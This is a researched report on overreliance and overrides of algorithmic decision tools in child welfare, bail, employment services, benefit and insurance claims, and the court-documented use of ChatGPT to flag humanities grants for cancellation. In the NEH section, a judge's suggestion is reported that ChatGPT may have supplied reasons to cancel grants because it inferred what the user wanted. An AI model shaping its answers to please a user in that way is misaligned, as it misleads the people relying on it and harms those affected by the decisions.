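The screeners may never have suspected that a score was wrong. The fault didn't affect families at random, and some of those with artificially low scores may have been the subject of especially alarming calls. A screener who acted on the call would have corrected the error without noticing it. This is still useful protection, but it works only when the person has a separate source of information that supports the right decision.

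Allegheny's screeners could check a score against the call itself and the original records, which were accurate even when the software misread them. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these things probably helped screeners avoid following wrong scores, but are unsure what effect explanations from the software would have had. Explanations might have exposed the false zeros, or they might have led screeners to think they didn't need to open the records. People in laboratory experiments follow wrong advice much more readily, and they often have nothing comparable to check it against.

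### The racial gap with and without the workers

Whether workers' discretion makes child welfare fairer is a separate question from whether it catches errors. Fogliato and colleagues measured the share of reports that Allegheny County investigated before and after it introduced the tool. They compared these figures with the share the county would have investigated if it had chosen reports by highest score alone.

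| Reports about | Before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Other children | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Children in poorer neighbourhoods | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Children in other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The tool alone would have produced a racial gap of 15 percentage points, but the workers' decisions kept it at nine, the same as before the tool arrived. The 15-point estimate comes from a simulation that uses the scores screeners saw, including the faulty ones, which could have affected the result.

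Workers responded to a rise in the score in much the same way whatever the child's race. The racial gap in their decisions was smaller than the tool's because they also considered things such as what the caller had said. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose work Haim and Vaithianathan summarise, judged the tool more favourably. They found that it reduced disparities between Black and white children in screening, the opening of cases and removals from home.

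If children in one group are in more danger, closing the gap in investigation rates would leave some of them unprotected. Fogliato and colleagues could not check this because they had no measure of later harm to children whom nobody visited. Grimon and Mills had such a measure. They estimate that following their Colorado algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated, with no sign that the extra visits would have further reduced harm to those groups.

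Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and with the tool the difference largely disappeared. This is the trial's most striking racial result, but it needs more caution because the whole trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

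### What caseworkers do with a score they dislike

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers discussing 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced its tool. Transcripts can show what caseworkers thought of a score, which statistics on decisions can't. Only some teams had access to the score, and they were supposed to discuss the case and reach a view before looking at it.

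Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored the ones in between. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a middling score didn't help. One person called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed the actual probability of a foster-care placement for each score. Teams could have used this to set a cut-off, but nobody discussed the probabilities.

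When a score matched what caseworkers had already decided, they welcomed it, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. When it didn't match, caseworkers looked for reasons the tool might be wrong. Some reasons were good, such as a new step-parent in the child's home or a social worker already visiting the family, which the tool could not take into account. Others were guesses about how the tool worked, and some of those were wrong. For instance, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool didn't use criminal records.

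The score changed only two decisions. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, the team had planned to take no action on an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they proposed a joint investigation to the colleagues handling that case. Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no relationship between the score and the decision to investigate.

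These meetings look like a case of underreliance, but the transcripts aren't enough to confirm this, because the researchers didn't follow the children afterwards. The Colorado trial also found no relationship between scores and investigations, and children there seem to have benefited anyway. The two counties differed in when teams saw the score, which may matter a good deal. Teams in the trial looked it up before they deliberated, so it could influence their discussion, while teams in Douglas County looked it up after reaching a view, when the main thing left to do was defend it. Having people reach a view before they see advice is a form of cognitive forcing, and it may lead them to dismiss good advice along with the bad.

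### Judges who override a bail algorithm

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. In many places an algorithm estimates the risk of pretrial misconduct, such as missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judge can override the recommendation.

It is hard to tell whether the overrides are good decisions. If the judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have behaved, just as a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Released defendants with the same score may not be a fair comparison, because the judge may have seen something worrying about the detained ones that the algorithm missed.

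In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed a way around the problem that uses differences in leniency between judges. Rambjer (2025) sets out the steps in *Prediction versus Discretion*, which applies the same method to Swedish jobseekers.

Suppose the algorithm would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. The aim is to estimate what share of that group would commit misconduct if a court released them all. No judge releases them all, but some come close. Imagine that strict judges release 80% of the group and 14% of those they release commit misconduct, while lenient judges release 90% and 16% of those they release do. (These numbers are invented.) If cases reach judges at random, both sets of judges start with similar defendants, so the difference in misconduct rates comes from whom they choose to release. A straight line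 through the two points reaches 18% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate for the algorithm.

The last step is to find a judge who also releases 80% of all defendants. If 20% of the people she releases commit misconduct, she has done worse than the algorithm would have. The release rates must be equal because any judge can reduce misconduct by locking up more people. The method assumes nothing about judges' skill or knowledge, but it does assume that the line continues in the same way beyond the most lenient judges, which is safer when some of them release nearly everyone.

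By this measure, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The data come from a single US city and begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary. The 90% is a share of judges, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten overrides were wrong. It also doesn't mean that judges would do better without an algorithm.

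The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues have suggestive evidence that these judges did better because they were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. The results therefore support finding out which judges' overrides improve decisions, more than they support abolishing overrides. A court could find this out only by tracking each judge's results.

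Public pressure doesn't seem to improve the other judges' decisions. A paper by the same researchers, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), studied judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

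Judges also respond to a recommendation itself, apart from any information it contains. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences judges face for their decisions. One plausible reason is that a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend if a released defendant commits a crime.

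### Swedish caseworkers and the unemployed

Sweden's public employment service uses an algorithm to estimate how likely a jobseeker is to find work within six months. It recommends that people with good prospects search on their own and that the rest join a programme, such as job coaching or vocational training. A caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score, talks to the jobseeker, and decides. Rambjer analysed 130,705 of these decisions, made by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will meet, so the match is more or less random.

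Caseworkers overrode the recommendation 13.5% of the time. The algorithm was 68% accurate, compared with 57% for random classification, so caseworkers should have had plenty of errors to correct. Yet only 20% of them did better than the algorithm at identifying people who would find a job on their own. Compared with never overriding, overriding at the average rate also seems to have lowered the share of people in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. After a year the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance, though the evidence on earnings still suggested a loss.

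Poor judgement is only part of the explanation, because some overrides that look like bad predictions in the statistics may not have been predictions. When caseworkers overrode a recommendation for job search assistance, they had to record why. In 502 cases they wrote that the person had a high chance of finding work, and that group's employment rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than expected from a random selection of jobseekers. In 195 other cases the jobseeker had declined the programme, and that group's rate was 32 points below the random benchmark. Caseworkers can insist on a programme, but some evidently chose not to. Others recorded that the person didn't qualify because they were on a company's board.

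The caseworkers also changed who got help. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden, a larger difference than Rambjer thinks their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap by sending 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of people born in Sweden, but their overrides lowered employment among people born in Sweden and had no measurable effect on employment among immigrants.

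In Sweden, the caseworkers who outperformed the algorithm overrode it less often than the others did. They had no more experience and no higher pay, so agencies could not have used either to identify them in advance.

### Why overrides seem to help in some offices and not others

The studies seem to disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The Colorado trial compared workers who had a score with workers who did not, and the workers with a score did better. The bail and Swedish studies compared people who had an algorithm's recommendation with the algorithm alone, and most of the people did worse. Workers in the same office could do better with a score than without one and still do worse than the algorithm alone. Grimon and Mills attempted the second comparison too, but could not tell with any confidence whether the teams or the algorithm did better.

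A real difference remains, and the information available to staff probably explains much of it. The Colorado tool had no information about the new allegation, which is often the most important fact in the case, so every team had something essential to add. Grimon and Mills even suggest that agencies might get better results by leaving some information out of a tool, so that staff know what their own job is. That advice may become outdated, because all the child welfare tools here are statistical models that work from administrative records and cannot read a caller's account. Staff would have less to contribute when working with a language model, which can read one.

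However, extra information doesn't guarantee better decisions. Judges see the defendant in court and Swedish caseworkers talk to the jobseeker, but for most of them this didn't measurably improve their decisions. Vivid details can mislead as well as inform. Child welfare workers in Colorado also decide in teams, where a colleague can object to a weak argument, while judges and employment caseworkers usually decide alone. Grimon and Mills found some signs that larger teams used the tool more fairly, but the county didn't set team sizes at random.

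The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. The bail study judged people by pretrial misconduct, which is also what the algorithm predicts. A judge who releases a risky defendant because he is the only person caring for a child may have a good reason, but the study would count only the misconduct. In Colorado, the algorithm predicted foster care while the researchers measured hospital visits, so workers could do well on that measure without agreeing with the algorithm.

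Rambjer explains that judging officials by whether they choose the highest-risk people can be misleading, because those people don't always benefit most from help. Detention stops almost any defendant from committing misconduct outside, so it prevents the most misconduct where the risk is highest. But the person least likely to find a job may gain nothing from a training course, and a family with a score of 20 may have had a home visit from an investigator last month, so another visit may add little. An official who overrides the score to help someone who would benefit more is making a good decision, even though she appears to be ignoring risk. Sweden's caseworkers may have been trying to do this, but the employment figures suggest that they weren't good at it.

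Whether officials should overrule a risk score also depends on how much fairness counts. Someone who cares only about employment would tell Swedish caseworkers to follow the algorithm, while someone who also wants equal access to programmes might let them overrule it and accept a small loss of jobs. But agencies can't assume that overrides will make decisions fairer. Fogliato and colleagues cite Albright's work on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and the racial gap in detention grew.

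## Error and appeal records from benefit and health insurance claims

When a benefits agency or health insurer refuses a claim, the claimant can usually appeal, and the agency or insurer records whether the refusal was upheld. These records cover far more decisions than any field study, but they include only refusals that somebody contested, so readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from them.

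### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

A claim typically goes first to software, which compares it with the rules and the records on file. The software may approve the claim, request more evidence or mark it for refusal. A reviewer then confirms or changes the result for at least some claims. If the reviewer refuses the claim, the claimant can appeal to someone else, often with new evidence.

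Appeal records include the software's mistakes only if the reviewer misses them and the claimant appeals. They omit mistakes that the reviewer corrects. They also omit claims that the software wrongly approved, because claimants have no reason to appeal when they are paid. Some of the refusals overturned on appeal were the reviewer's mistake, not the software's.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage, and they often require *prior authorisation*, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment. They made nearly 53 million such decisions in 2024 and refused 7.7% of requests, according to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals but won 80.7% of those appeals.

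The four-in-five success rate among appeals overstates the share of refusals that were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A better measure comes from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose staff checked a random sample of refusals and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

| Way of counting | Refusals per 1,000 |
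|---|---|
| Overturned on appeal | 93 |
| Wrong, according to the inspector general's sample | 130 |
| Wrong, if uncontested refusals were as bad as contested ones | 807 |

The first two figures come from different years and measure different things, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the number of uncorrected wrong refusals. An overturned refusal may also have been reasonable when it was made, for example if the insurer refused a request because a document was missing, then approved it on appeal when the document arrived.

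The three figures combine decisions made with and without an AI tool, so none of them is an AI tool's error rate. They also leave out treatments that doctors never requested because they expected a refusal or found the paperwork too burdensome. AcademyHealth believes that prior authorisation reduces care most by discouraging these requests.

### Michigan's fraud findings and Australia's Robodebt

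Two older benefit systems did serious harm even though people could appeal. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a system that looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without an official examining the case. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped checking, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount.

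The agency later reviewed these cases and found that 85% of about 40,000 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong. So were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff played some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but staff involvement wasn't enough to make the findings reliable.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed, and the government would demand some of her benefits back. Members of the appeals tribunal had been ruling against the method since 2017, but each successful appeal cancelled only one person's debt. The government neither challenged those rulings nor stopped using averages.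 It eventually agreed to refund about A$721 million.

Both systems followed fixed rules and did roughly what their designers intended. The fault lay in acting on their outputs without checking them, and in making people who often had few records or little money prove the outputs wrong.

### How Medicare's WISeR programme works

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026. That month, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year test of the requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. About 207,500 people in the six states received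 at least one of these services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes how a private technology company handles the requests in each state. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company checks that the request is complete, then uses software and clinicians to compare the patient's records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

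The software can approve straightforward requests almost immediately, but it can only recommend a refusal. A clinician must review the request and confirm that it doesn't meet the rules before it is refused. The companies can also dismiss a request without medical review if, for example, the patient's Medicare number is wrong, and the doctor then has to start again.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as many times as she likes, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. But she can formally appeal only after providing the treatment, billing Medicare and having the claim denied. Many doctors will be reluctant to do that when they know Medicare won't pay, so WISeR's appeal records will probably miss most of the refusals that doctors disagree with.

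### What the companies earn from refusals

The companies are not neutral judges of these requests, because CMS pays them a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse one. For a request made in advance, the formula is

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The regional benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on that service in the area. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so companies don't earn money for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on how the company scores on measures such as timeliness.

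With an invented benchmark of $2,000 and discount of 10%, a company would earn $450 for a refusal if it had a good quality score, or $405 if it had the worst score. It would earn nothing for an approval, a refusal it reverses when the doctor resubmits within 120 days, or a refusal overturned on appeal.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* defends this arrangement. CMS pays a company only once per patient for each service, and the company must bear the cost of every resubmission, so it has a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the programme.

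The argument about resubmissions is persuasive only for refusals that doctors contest, because if a doctor gives up after a wrong refusal, the company has no further costs and keeps the fee. The quality multiplier is also a weak deterrent on its own, since a company with the worst score could make up the lost income with about 11% more refusals that stand. CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a newsletter article that is highly critical of WISeR.

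According to a CMS fact sheet for doctors, the clinicians who must confirm each refusal work for the same companies. Their employer earns more when they confirm a proposed refusal than when they override it, though that doesn't mean they approve refusals automatically.

### Approval rates and the released records

In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health approves about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. This means that about 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first are approved later. Human review makes a large difference if Cohere's physicians approve these requests before any refusal goes out, but much of the increase may reflect better paperwork if doctors' offices have to send more documents first.

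The other 16% of requests remained refused, about twice the 7.7% refusal rate in Medicare Advantage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that WISeR's refusal rates are inappropriately high, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. They may be, but the comparison with Medicare Advantage is poor evidence for it. CMS chose WISeR's services because it suspected overuse, while Medicare Advantage insurers review a much wider range of care, so WISeR's refusal rate should be higher even if all its decisions are correct.

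EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the programme and has since published about 1,800 pages. In the first batch, released in September, EFF found that two of the companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Washington's contractor Virtix Health, had refused more requests than it approved. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. A patient's chance of approval therefore seems to have depended partly on which company handled their state, although the companies are supposed to apply the same national rules, with some regional ones.

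*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduced another 800 pages of records in October. They include letters from the first three months of the pilot in which CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct their performance. The letters described slow responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS had also required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan because the company missed the 72-hour deadline.

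The delays are serious administrative failures. One request went unanswered for 83 days, and doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. But the records on delays give little idea of how accurate the software is, because the speed of a decision doesn't show whether it was correct. EFF asked for any tests of the software's accuracy or bias, and says that important questions about the AI remain unanswered.

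The evidence of wrong refusals comes mainly from individual doctors. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* describes a radiologist in Tulsa, James Webb, who recorded four times that a patient had no numbness. Oklahoma's contractor, Humata Health, refused the operation because of numbness. A doctor in Arizona requested a neck injection for a patient and received a refusal that referred to the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI made up or garbled such details, although the head of Humata said he hadn't heard of this happening.

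A hurried clinician could have made the same mistakes, so these cases don't establish that the software was at fault. They are better evidence that human review failed, because a clinician was supposed to check each doctor's request before the refusal went out, and the requests contained the correct information.

### The government's defence

The Trump administration says WISeR protects patients and taxpayers from unnecessary treatment. It estimates that up to $1.8 billion of the $3 billion Medicare spent on the targeted services may have gone on fraud, waste or abuse, and it cites human clinical review as a safeguard (Office of Management and Budget, *Statement of Administration Policy*, 2026). The White House issued the statement on 16 July, when Senate Democrats tried to bring up a resolution to end the programme. Republicans blocked it by 50 votes to 46. Mike Crapo, the Republican chair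 of the Senate Finance Committee, said that clinicians "not technological machines" made the final decision when problems arose (Wilkerson, *GOP blocks effort to end Medicare test of AI prior authorization*, 2026).

There is good evidence that prior authorisation can reduce waste. AcademyHealth describes a study of Medicare's prior authorisation rules for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, a service with well-documented abuse. Under the rules, spending on the rides fell by 77%, with no detectable harm to patients' health or access to care. Skin substitutes look like another suitable target. Medicare spent over 20 times as much on them in 2024 as in 2019, while Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted their use, spent about 93% less on them for similar patients.

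However, skin substitutes account for 83% of spending on the services WISeR covers but only 9% of the patients who receive those services. KFF found that 86% of these patients are treated for orthopaedic pain. Spending on everything except skin substitutes rose by 6.6% in five years, more slowly than Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services as a whole. CMS also cut the price of skin substitutes nationwide in January 2026, which it expects to reduce spending on them by nearly 90% with or without WISeR. The case for the programme is therefore weakest for patients with orthopaedic pain, the largest group it affects.

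A study by Neprash and Barnett compared use of the targeted services in the six states with use in the rest of the country from January to June 2026. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). These figures include treatments that doctors never requested, which don't appear in records of refusals and appeals. Neprash said researchers don't yet know whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. To find out, they would need to follow the patients, as Grimon and Mills did with children in Colorado.

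### Errors in veterans' disability claims

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays compensation to veterans for injuries or illnesses connected to their military service. Since December 2021, it has used a tool called Automated Decision Support to prepare some claims. The tool gathers a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and writes a summary. It also checks whether the file contains enough evidence, and orders a medical examination if it doesn't. A human rater then uses the summary as a reference when deciding whether the veteran qualifies and how much to pay.

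If the tool misses a relevant record or fails to order a necessary examination, the rater may never notice. The law requires VA to help veterans gather evidence, so this counts as an error even if the rater judges the available evidence correctly. VA recorded more than 66,000 such errors in the 2021 fiscal year and over 329,000 in 2026, about five times as many. These figures include both human and automated mistakes, which VA doesn't separate. They come from an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, published by KSL.

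VA denies that the tool is to blame. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, said the number of refusals going to higher-level review, in which a more senior reviewer looks at the claim again, quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. VA records these errors only when a veteran contests a decision, so more reviews will uncover more errors.

That could explain most of the increase. If errors per review had stayed the same, four times as many reviews would have raised the total from 66,000 to 264,000, accounting for about three-quarters of the rise to 329,000. But the growth in reviews doesn't explain why reviewers sent back 35% of decisions in 2026, up from 23% in 2021. One might expect that share to fall as more people ask for reviews, because the newcomers would tend to have weaker cases. Slaven did not respond to The Beam's figures on this.

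VA has also been deciding many more claims, but the growth is much too small to account for a fivefold increase in errors. By its own count, VA decided about 1.5 million claims in 2021 and 2.5 million in 2024. Even if the total had reached three million by 2026, recorded errors would have risen from about four per 100 claims to 11. These rates are rough, because one claim can contain several errors and VA may review a claim in a later year than the one in which it decided it.

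These figures make it likely that evidence collection got worse, at least for the decisions that veterans contested, but they don't show that the tool caused this. The 2022 PACT Act brought in many new toxic exposure claims, which can need complicated medical evidence. Lawyers may also have become better at spotting errors. Because VA introduced the tool gradually and for only some conditions, it could compare the share of decisions sent back with and without the tool. That comparison would be much better evidence than the national totals.

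In 2025, a judge at the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between the tool's summary and a veteran's actual records. VA had refused the veteran's asthma claim without examining him for asthma. Employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed important details.

VA's overall accuracy figures look much better. A senior official, Margarita Devlin, told Congress in April 2026 that staff had decided close to 94% of individual conditions correctly over the previous year, the highest rate in two years. Both sets of figures could be right, because hers comes from a sample that includes approved claims, while higher-level reviews cover only decisions that veterans dispute. The sample is a better guide to VA's decisions as a whole, but a two-year comparison can't show whether accuracy fell when VA introduced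 the tool in 2021.

VA plans to use the tool on 90% of claims by the end of 2027. After that, it will have few similar claims handled without the tool for comparison.

### Private insurers and predictions of how long patients need care

In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee published its investigation into how private Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for care after a hospital stay, such as time in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of these requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Over the same period, it was automating more of its reviews.

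The investigation showed that refusals rose sharply and that insurers were using predictive technology in this area. It did not separate the effect of the technology from that of other changes in policy or staff. According to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*, the subcommittee also said its data suggested that insurers were "intentionally targeting" expensive care. This inference about motives is weaker than the subcommittee's findings about refusal rates.

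In June 2026, the health department's inspector general reported that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals. Insurers reversed 95% of the nursing home refusals that people appealed. These figures support the complaint that insurers refuse too much care, but they don't show which refusals involved AI. According to KFF Health News, 84% of commercial insurers in a 2025 survey used AI tools. Insurers consistently say AI doesn't refuse requests, and some states now require a clinician to make that decision.

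The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, UnitedHealthcare's parent company, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off payment while patients still needed care. UnitedHealth says that the tool is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the families continue suing for breach of contract, without deciding whether their account was true.

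The families allege that the tool has an error rate of 90%, because more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned. But they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If so, the 90% is based on about two refusals in every 1,000, probably among the least defensible, and doesn't show how many of the other 998 were wrong.

A lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, tests whether a doctor's signature counts as review. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's software checked claims against lists of approved treatments, and that its doctors then rejected the mismatches in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this and says the software speeds up payment. A federal court in California let key parts of the lawsuit proceed, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The court held that automation without adequate human oversight could breach an insurer's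 legal duties to its members even when clinicians took part. It has not found that Cigna's doctors handled claims as the plaintiffs allege.

The families suing UnitedHealth allege that managers told employees to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict estimated, and that employees risked discipline if they didn't. If company records confirm this, the instructions may be the most revealing evidence in the case, because they would show that employees could hardly ever override the tool and that almost every mistake in its estimates affected a patient's care.

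## Court rulings, inquiries and press investigations of particular decisions

Appeal records show outcomes but rarely what an official saw on the screen and did next. Courts can order an agency to hand over its emails and make its staff testify, and inspectors can interview the people involved. In 2026, an American court and a British police inspectorate each reconstructed a decision in which public servants had used a chatbot. The evidence on wrongful arrests and military strikes is thinner, because most of it comes from reporters, lawyers and insiders.

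### How ChatGPT labelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the US agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and individual grantees sued. Judge Colleen McMahon's ruling of 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* gives the fullest account of what happened, drawing on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

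Outside experts, agency staff and a national council normally assess applications to the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) before the chair decides. The agency had almost never cancelled a grant, and an official with about 20 years there could recall only "a couple" of cancellations. But in January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and a few related subjects as high, medium, low or "not applicable".

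In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut federal spending. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grants or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and made lists of "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

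Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". For each one, he pasted in the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and to explain its answer in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

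One project, "How the City Became Plastic", was a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste rules. ChatGPT answered yes, summarised the description and added "#DEI", without giving a reason. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a project in West Texas in which veterans and other residents would read war literature, because the project "focuses on veterans".

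The plastics answer fits no ordinary definition of DEI, but the two answers about veterans fit a pattern in which ChatGPT says yes whenever an ethnic minority is named. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons to cancel grants because it inferred that Fox wanted them. Nobody tested this. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any project relates "at all" to an undefined idea.

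Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff ratings to make the final lists. The government couldn't name any grant he had spared because he disagreed with a "yes" from ChatGPT. DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants as DEI-related, though some were probably listed because of the staff ratings rather than ChatGPT's answers.

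### Who made the decision

The decision legally belonged to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who received the lists but didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. When lawyers later showed him some of the explanations, he agreed that they made little sense. In one of them, ChatGPT had written that a project to digitise old books with movable flaps was promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

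On 1 April, McDonald asked Fox to spare the grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's signature and sent them.

McDonald, the responsible official, had formally approved every cancellation. But he could examine the outputs and not change the result, so his approval did not protect anyone.

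Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, describes DOGE as rubber-stamping ChatGPT's output. That fairly describes how Fox handled the explanations, but DOGE had already settled on its aim. On the day Fox and Cavanaugh first met NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants", which listed 1,295 grants whose unspent money, he wrote, "can presumably be clawed back".

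DOGE eventually listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 that the Biden administration had awarded. Roughly 420 of the cancelled grants were not among the 1,057 labelled DEI. Officials who were prepared to cancel about 97% of the grants would probably have reached much the same result without ChatGPT, which quickly supplied them with written reasons.

Fox also defended many of the answers under oath. ChatGPT had answered yes for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an outbreak of anti-Black violence after the American Civil War, and Fox agreed because the film was "focused on a singular race". Overreliance therefore describes only part of the case. The plastics history is a good example of overreliance, but for the documentary Fox and ChatGPT applied the same criterion, which Fox had chosen.

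The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders, and that if anyone had classified grants by their viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and set the criterion, which made ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming a chatbot for invented court cases in a brief. She ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

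Someone who read the applications carefully might have saved the plastics history, but the talks about Chinese American veterans would still have failed, because the test counted any mention of a minority against a project. Ascher concludes that agencies should use language models only where officials can meaningfully check the results. That is good advice, but the ruling is mainly about officials who used an unlawful criterion, and it would apply equally if they had sorted all the applications by hand.

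Ascher also points out that the exchange with ChatGPT gave the court unusually direct evidence of the government's motives. Fox would have left much less evidence if he had made the same judgements in his head. The evidence was still slow to emerge. The notices told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's priorities and didn't mention ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which covered the keyword searches or the use of AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered a fuller disclosure.

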